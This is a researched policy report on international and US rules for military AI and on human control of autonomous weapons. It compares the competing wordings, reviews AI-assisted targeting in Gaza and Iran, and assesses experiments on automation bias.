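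Some of the wording of the *Call to Action* seems to come from the national documents. Devitt and colleagues had warned that adopting AI too late could cause a "military disadvantage" and adopting it too early "inadvertent harms". The *Call to Action* repeats this warning almost word for word. It also uses the phrase "previously unimaginable quantities of data", from the British policy of the year before. Agreement between these texts is therefore weaker evidence than if each government had reached the same view independently.

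Fifty-seven states, including the United States and China, supported the *Call to Action*. The organisers had not invited Russia, and the law-journal note lists Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa among the notable absentees.

In September 2024, REAIM (2024) in Seoul produced a *Blueprint for Action*. It identifies uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It calls on states to develop national strategies and standards and to maintain "appropriate human involvement", with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It also says work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*, South Korean officials said the document covered much the same ground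 as existing texts such as the US declaration. But the *Blueprint* also covers nuclear weapons, which the declaration's ten measures do not mention. It says states should maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using them.

More than 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint*, but China did not. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to the wording on nuclear weapons. Supporters describe the text in different ways. The Spanish Foreign Ministry has summarised it as ensuring "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and some states prefer because it requires informed human decisions over individual attacks. But the *Blueprint* uses the word "meaningful" only once, about engaging with young people.

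The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, was supposed to move from principles to practice. The *Pathways to Action* that REAIM published there invites states to review the legality of new weapons, keep audit trails, report incidents, link each system to the uses they have tested it for, and train operators before they use a system. It encourages each state to appoint an official such as a chief responsible AI officer. It says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, that the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", and that states should share information about their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security". Its suggestions are more detailed than those in either earlier summit text, but the wording is still mild, inviting states to "consider" risk assessments and "promote" testing.

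Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration there, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number rose to 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July. The list includes the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Eight of NATO's 32 members are not on it, although the alliance has its own AI principles.

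### Military AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, Resolution 79/239, in December 2024. Under the resolution, states, international organisations and others could submit their views on the opportunities and risks, and the Secretary-General included states' submissions in a report. UNIDIR (2025) credits the earlier initiatives with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons, which states discuss in separate UN talks.

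A second resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025 and called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, planned for June 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, therefore rejects the suggestion that the UN process competes with the summits and caused the fall in support at A Coruña. One advantage of the UN process is that every member state can take part, including those that stayed away from the summits. So far it has produced discussion but no rules on how armed forces use AI.

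### Does support shrink as the wording becomes more specific?

*Charting the way forward*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes reliable technology and an appropriate role for human judgement as increasingly accepted commitments, though without a specific blueprint for defence. If that acceptance depends on the commitments being vague, support should fall as texts become more specific.

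The summit figures only partly fit this prediction. Support rose from 57 states for the *Call to Action* in 2023 to more than 60 for the *Blueprint* in 2024, although the *Blueprint* was more specific. The Political Declaration is also more specific than the *Call to Action*, and more than 50 states accepted it. Summit support then fell sharply for the *Pathways*, the most detailed of the summit texts. RSIS treats the number of endorsements as a measure of states' willingness to accept limits on military AI.

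But the *Pathways* may have lost support for other reasons. Several attendees told Reuters (2026) that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. The list of endorsers partly supports this explanation. Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia all endorsed the US declaration in 2023 but were missing from the 2026 list. They had already accepted testing, training and senior oversight, so a general dislike of detailed wording is unlikely to explain their absence. They may have objected to a particular new clause, or not wanted to sign a text that the United States had declined.

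There is better evidence that states resist specific wording when it affects a capability they value. China did not support the *Blueprint* because of its clause on nuclear weapons, and the *Pathways* has no such clause. RSIS points out that an expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The *Pathways* also left out the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, which RSIS attributes to states' reluctance to pay for new institutions. China did not support the *Pathways* either, so the nuclear clause cannot have been the only obstacle in 2026.

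The General Assembly's vote on Resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, is a clearer test because it concerned a single subject. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States, which had endorsed the *Blueprint* and its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons a year earlier. A new US administration had taken office in between, which may explain part of the change.

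## What "human control" requires in military rules

The summit declarations call on states to keep "appropriate" human involvement in the use of force, but they are too vague for a soldier to act on. The rules are more detailed for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Campaigners, diplomats and the US Department of Defense have argued over the wording of these rules for more than a decade. Almost all accept that people should control such weapons in some sense, but they disagree about whether a person must decide just before the weapon strikes, when a commander launches it, or when officials approve its design.

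### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It started from two claims that it expected nearly everyone to accept: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to rule out both cases.

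It also said that control would require whoever plans or launches an attack to have enough information about the target area, why a system has proposed a particular target, and the weapon's likely effects there. A person would have to start the attack by a deliberate act, and the people responsible would have to answer for the outcome. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time.

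Much depends on what counts as one attack. The law of war gives duties to the people who plan and decide on an attack. If an army could call a week of strikes across a province a single attack, one decision at the start would satisfy the wording. Article 36 therefore wanted people to make legal judgements about individual attacks, with limits on area and time. A commander who sends a weapon over one field for ten minutes can know roughly what is in the field, but no commander can know what will be in a whole province over the following week.

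The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps its victims, has adopted the phrase "human control" and put it in the full title of a statement to states, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Its reading is in one respect less strict than the phrase suggests. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of talks in Geneva, the ICRC's delegate agreed with several states that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A weapon could therefore choose which vehicle to hit and still be under human control, if its user could anticipate and limit what it would do.

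In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes to secure human control by limiting targets. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a journey. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change its status in the meantime.

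### Appropriate levels of human judgment

DoD had chosen different wording before the campaign began. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09, which requires DoD to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Innovation Board later borrowed the phrase for its "responsible" principle.

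Requiring an "appropriate" level of human judgement differs from requiring "meaningful human control", Article 36's phrase, in two ways. Control implies the power to change what a weapon is doing, but a commander can exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use it. "Meaningful" also sets a minimum, though a vague one, whereas an appropriate level may be high or very low.

The American delegation explained the word "appropriate" at UN talks in April 2016. It argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. The right level, it said, depends on the tasks the weapon performs, how the operator interacts with it, where the fighting takes place, whether civilians are nearby, and the purpose of the mission. It added that a computer may do some tasks better than a person, and that a flexible standard could also cope with technology not yet invented.

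A rule that required the same human involvement for a ship's gun and a drone over a city would be wrong for at least one of them. The Phalanx gun on American warships shoots down incoming missiles, and a sailor who had to approve each burst would probably be too late. Singapore's delegate made the same point in 2026 about air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds.

Critics reply that a standard that adapts to every circumstance cannot be violated. If an officer decides that very little judgement is appropriate and the weapon hits a wedding, investigators can say they would have chosen a higher level, but not that the officer fell short of a required one. The criticism is fair if the phrase stands alone. "Meaningful" has a similar weakness, since someone has to decide what is meaningful. Article 36 tried to fix this by listing what a person must know and do in an attack, while DoD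 added procedures for building and approving weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

When DoD issued the directive, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as malfunctions, human error, lost communications and enemy hacking. The directive is therefore mainly a safety rule. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that DoD revised it in January 2023 because technology, DoD's own structure and the security environment had changed, but that the core stayed the same. The revision replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive defines an operator as a person.

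The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The 2023 version also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that only recommends targets to a person. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticises officials for still looking for autonomy in the drone or missile, when software that assigns targets to many drones may soon make the lethal decision. It argues that the definition should cover any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator.

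DoD has to test the weapons the directive covers in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time its commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures from causing unintended engagements and outsiders from taking it over. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. If the software changes, for example through machine learning, DoD has to test the weapon again. The 2023 revision also gave the AI Ethical Principles of 2020 the force of a formal directive, at least for weapons, by requiring weapons that use AI to follow them.

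In addition to the usual reviews, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. Before DoD fields the weapon, the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it again.

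Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one of them is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact, it must not choose new targets for itself.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
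- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, although the legal review is still required. Commanders are most likely to want a new weapon quickly during a war, so the waiver is available when the review would be most inconvenient.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although news reports often describe American policy as keeping a "human in the loop". It also does not ban any type of weapon. The exemption for defensive systems does not cover autonomous weapons that target people, but DoD could develop one if the senior officials agreed. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

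So the directive does contain rules that someone could break, as a programme manager would by fielding an autonomous weapon without testing or approval. But these rules mostly cover what officials must do before a battle, and DoD usually doesn't disclose the results of its reviews, so outsiders would find it hard to notice a violation.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that to keep it current with AI. The update must promote AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy of faster adoption.

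The memorandum also requires AI systems used in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in it. The new definition is firmer than the old phrase in one way, because a weapon that nobody can observe or correct would clearly fail it. But it does not require a human decision before the weapon strikes. Staff who watched a weapon hit the wrong truck and corrected its software that evening could argue that they had monitored the outcome and taken corrective action.

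The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. DoD does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. It is therefore unclear whether the new definition will replace the duty to allow for human judgement or add to it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts does the drafting. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

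The clause on human control became weaker in successive drafts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version from November 2024 that would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contained that prohibition. It stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and that states "should" ensure it. The measures it listed included having a person assess the legal obligations, limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and making sure it can be deactivated in time or has a self-destruct mechanism.

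In den Bosch also moved the clause from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. This affects the clause's legal weight, because states already have to obey existing law but can refuse a new obligation.

"Context-appropriate" is close to the American "appropriate", and the chair knew it could have the same effect. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether using the term meant acknowledging that people might exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects its target.

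In the group's last week, which began on 31 August 2026, he proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only judgment. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest that people had to control a weapon continuously while it operated. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, and the decision to activate it. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human, but the United Kingdom answered that human control is only part of the control that may be necessary. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new.

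Delegates also disagreed on whether the measures in the text were obligations. Canada regarded them as context-dependent options, not cumulative duties. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said the measures set no maximum area or duration and were already a bare minimum, so weakening them further would make them meaningless.

The group adopted its report by consensus. It is officially dated Friday 4 September, but delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished early on Saturday. The final text kept the new word order. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed its recognition that human control and judgement are necessary, but reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The text no longer refers to predictability,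 reliability, explainability and traceability, although the ICRC had argued a few weeks earlier that the passage containing these terms had to stay. The chair's summary keeps part of the idea by mentioning a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch does not say which state asked for each deletion. If the United States asked for this one, it opposed in Geneva two words, "reliable" and "traceable", that are headings in its own AI principles.

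The agreement on wording did not settle its meaning. On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Under Russia's reading, a state could hardly breach the clause, and critics say the same of the American phrase.

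The parties then met in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they do so, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The proposal failed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide whether it is binding only when the draft is complete. Russia objected throughout the week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Britain, Japan and South Korea were more willing to support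 human involvement in a declaration than in a treaty. Britain and Japan had endorsed the A Coruña declaration on military AI earlier in the year, and South Korea had hosted the summit before it.

### One loitering munition under each wording

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles in a wood beside a village. The munition can stay in the air for two hours, and its software can recognise armoured vehicles and attack one without an operator's approval. An operator can watch through its camera and call off an attack as long as the radio link holds.

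DoD would class the munition as semi-autonomous, and the senior review would not apply, if the operator picks out one tank on the screen and the munition attacks only that tank. The munition is autonomous if its software looks for any armoured vehicle in the wood. The UN group drew a similar line. Its chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category of target and let it choose within that category, it still counts as an autonomous weapon. The table assumes that the commander has given the system only a category and let it choose.

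| Wording | Before launch | While the munition circles | Must a person approve the vehicle it hits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, Article 36 | Learn what is in the wood and the village and how the software recognises targets; keep the area and time small enough for that knowledge to stay accurate | Be able to intervene in time | Not necessarily, but the launch must be an informed decision about this attack |
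| Meaningful human control, ICRC | Exclude people as targets; allow only objects such as tanks; limit the area and duration | Be able to control the effects, including by stopping the munition | No |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment, Directive 3000.09 | Use an approved weapon and trained operators; judge that the attack is lawful and within the rules of engagement | No fixed duty; the munition must break off or ask if it cannot finish within the intended time and area | No |
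| Context-appropriate human judgement and control, UN draft of December 2025 | Assess the legal obligations; limit target types, area, duration and number of strikes | Be able to deactivate the munition, or rely on self-destruction | No |
| Controllability, NSPM-11 | Make sure that staff can monitor the munition | Monitor it and correct it "as needed" | No |

The differences become clearer if the enemy jams the radio link after twenty minutes, just as villagers begin driving tractors through the wood. Under Article 36's wording, the commander should have programmed the munition to abort when it lost contact, because they can no longer intervene and what they knew at launch is out of date. The ICRC would reach much the same result by asking whether the commander could still limit the effects. Under the directive, the munition may continue until its time runs out if the commander judged at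 launch that this risk was acceptable. The rule that stops semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets after losing contact does not apply, because the software chooses the target. A self-destruct timer would meet the UN draft's measure on deactivation, but the munition could hit a tractor before the timer ran out. Under NSPM-11, the commander has lost the ability to monitor the munition, and the definition does not make clear whether they must prevent the strike or may correct the fault afterwards.

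If the munition hits a tractor, the law of war applies whichever wording the army has adopted, but the wording affects what evidence would count against the commander. Under Article 36's conditions, an investigator could ask what the commander knew about traffic through the wood and treat ignorance as a failure of control. Under the directive, a commander with an approved munition, a trained operator and a written reason for the launch would have a much better defence.

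## What human review amounts to in AI-assisted targeting

Most military AI sorts images, links phone numbers to addresses, or recommends targets for an officer to approve or reject. Because these decision-support systems do not fire weapons, the rules on autonomous weapons do not cover them, and a force that uses them can truthfully say that a human decides. Article 36's objection to people who press a button whenever a computer prompts them applies to these systems too.

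Software can also influence a decision without suggesting anything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that only combines sensor data into one picture for a commander. The value of a human decision therefore depends on what the person can see and how long they have to look.

### From sensor data to strike

Israel is the best-documented case, because its military has published its procedure and some of its soldiers have described departures from it. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that an intelligence analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes how this works in practice, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The table combines the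 two accounts.

| Step | What happens | What the person involved can see |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones, satellites, phone intercepts and other sources feed a shared database | Only a small part of the data |
| Nomination | Software suggests a building, or scores a person | The suggestion or score |
| Review | An analyst checks it against other intelligence | The information behind the prediction, if the analyst opens it |
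| Approval of the target | A senior officer approves it; for the pre-war target bank, a military lawyer did so too | A file that the analyst prepared |
| Decision to strike | A commander weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm | The file and an estimate of casualties, but not always whether an algorithm produced the finding |
| Strike | A crew or missile unit carries out the order | Coordinates, and sometimes live video |

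Everyone after the analyst relies on a file someone else prepared, so a wrong guess by the software can reach the commander looking like an established fact. Reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, and a former senior official told the Post that "everything was treated as the same". DoD's "traceable" principle, which does not bind Israel, is supposed to prevent this by giving relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology.

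### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other physical targets, and Lavender, which concerns people. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how Lavender probably works, using a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Engineers give an algorithm data about people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm finds characteristics they share, such as being in a particular chat group or often changing phones, and scores other residents of Gaza by how closely they match. Officers then choose the score above which a person can become a target. A lower threshold produces more targets and, usually, more mistakes.

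These tools greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and that it then generated 100 a day. In November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

The most serious allegations came in April 2024 from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Their report, archived by the AI Incident Database, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, and that its list contained up to 37,000 people at one point. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were there by mistake. But nobody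 has published the test behind the 10% figure, which also depends on how the army defined membership of an armed group.

The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, which helps explain the anonymity and makes the claims hard to check. Yuval Abraham, the reporter who interviewed them, told a conference that some of his sources see nothing wrong with what they did, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. So his sources are not all critics with a reason to exaggerate.

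The Post found a wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours per suggestion, with about 300 soldiers working around the clock to produce targets. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all, and another person said the only check at times was that the target was male.

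*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation in a footnote as evidence that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The investigation does show that many reviews took longer, but it also supports the claim that some involved almost no scrutiny. Practice most likely varied between units and over time, and outsiders cannot tell how common the worst practice was.

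The IDF says it is "completely false" that these systems autonomously select targets or that it uses them in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and says that neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. The statement, last updated in October 2026, is a reasonable answer to the claim that software chose whom to kill. It is a weaker answer to the claim that people approved the software's suggestions without properly checking them, because it mostly describes the rules, and the soldiers were describing times when their units relaxed or ignored them.

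Some of the decisions that most affected civilians had little to do with the software, such as the limit commanders set on civilian deaths per militant targeted. In 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, according to a former legal adviser. In the Gaza war it accepted about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, according to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which cites soldiers. Fast target production did, however, let commanders apply that limit far more often.

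Software also simplified the casualty estimates that commanders used. One unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the estimated population of the district. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the unit could pass the building to a commander. The method ignored switched-off phones and children without phones, and a commander who saw only the green light would not have known this.

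### Maven in Iran

The software company Palantir took over much of Project Maven after Google left following a protest by its employees. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and helps staff find and assign targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

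The Maven Smart System is now one of the most widely used systems in the American military. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered DoD to make it a formal programme with long-term status. The Marine Corps expanded its licences in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Poland signed a contract for the system in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

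Much of the growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. DoD's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Harper's conference audience that American forces had hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Brian Hudson writes in his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

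A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared the first day's targets weeks earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military AI, thinks operators' review time was "exceedingly small", and told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that mistakes would follow. He did not give a measured time, and DoD has not published one.

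The war's worst known error happened on its first day, when missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. DoD has not published its inquiry. Press reports, citing American officials, attribute the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The warnings were about old data in a target database, according to a CNN report that Σγούρδου (2026) summarises in Greek. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

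David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since American procedure requires a human to make it, but this is little evidence of how good the review was. A conscientious officer could have approved the strike in good faith from an out-of-date file, and another hour with the same file might not have helped. Somebody needed to compare the file with a recent picture of the building.

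The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added AI could help, because software may be good at noticing that a new image does not match an old database entry. But if staff did ignore warnings before Minab, more warnings will not help unless someone has to act on them.

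In an earlier case, the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two farm workers and maimed a third, who said they had been on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, which gave the commander a new target to judge during a raid, but it could not show who was inside.

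### Experiments on automation bias

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they did ten rounds in which they had either seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They answered, received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished its testing and training. In some rounds, participants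 received no advice.

The main analysis used the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, counting trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI knowledge. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 44% to 45% of trials, though this could reflect either distrust of the AI or confidence in their own first answer.

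The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that training helps. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with. In the untimed practice they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. The gap in the experiment's results remained after the analysis adjusted for this, but the cadets may differ from the public in other ways that the researchers did not measure.

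The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the researchers told them that the source had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they were told it was still in training. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference. So the cadets made sensible use of information about reliability, which Israeli commanders lacked if nobody told them that an algorithm had produced a finding.

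Real targeting is harder than the experiment. A cadet could compare a wing with a diagram, but no picture shows whether a man belongs to Hamas. Nobody in the experiment was exhausted or under pressure to produce more targets, and no lives were at stake. Everyone had a time limit in the main rounds, so the results cannot show how much better people would do with an hour per target. The researchers tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss dangers the software fails to flag.

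More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Users have good reason to trust a tool that is right nine times out of ten, and they may stop checking for the cases it gets wrong.

People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

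### The case for these systems

Supporters mainly claim that these systems speed up analysis, put more intelligence behind each strike, and leave human and legal review in place. The claim about speed is well supported. A former Israeli officer told the Post that one tool did a week's work on satellite photographs in 30 minutes, and the 18th Airborne Corps needed far fewer people. A country under attack can save lives on its own side by finding a rocket launcher before it fires.

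The second claim is plausible in principle. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage. But an army can use the time it saves either to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. According to the soldiers, the IDF in Gaza cut the required corroboration from two pieces of human intelligence to one while the number of targets rose sharply, so there was less human intelligence behind each target, even if the software had searched more data.

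Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. Harm increased, but without a list of the strikes that used Maven, nobody outside the US government can separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

Legal review seems to have survived in some form. The IDF requires an individual assessment of each strike, and American commanders still approve attacks. But a lawyer mostly judges whether a strike would be lawful if the facts in the file are true. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. He added that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for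 features that prevent civilian harm.

### What secrecy hides

Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where Israel used its tools, or to what extent analysts combined them with other intelligence. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on Maven's algorithms is classified. DoD has not published its findings on Minab. Hudson points out that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires DoD to pause operations, commission an independent audit or account publicly for the strike.

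Neither military has published how often its reviewers reject the software's suggestions, which would be one of the most useful figures. If analysts approve 99 suggestions out of 100, either the software is excellent or they are hardly checking its suggestions. An auditor with access to the files could find out which by re-examining a random sample of approved targets, including some that nobody has complained about.

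## Transparency in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies already answer to inspectors, judges and legislators who can read secret files. The OECD's transparency principle, however, is for the people a system affects, and an agency can rarely tell them much without exposing its sources (whoever supplies the information) or its methods (how it collects and analyses it). If an agency revealed that its software looks for people who often change phones, those people would keep the same phone. But someone who loses a job or a visa because the software wrongly flagged them cannot correct a mistake they don't know about.

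DoD dealt with a similar conflict by replacing transparency with traceability. American and British intelligence agencies kept the word "transparency" but changed who receives the information.

### The American principles of 2020

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other American intelligence agencies. In July 2020 it released six AI principles for them. Ben Huebner, who headed its office for civil liberties, privacy and transparency, told Breaking Defense (2020) that the principles "don't diminish our ability to achieve our national security mission". The Defense Innovation Board had given the Department of Defense much the same assurance.

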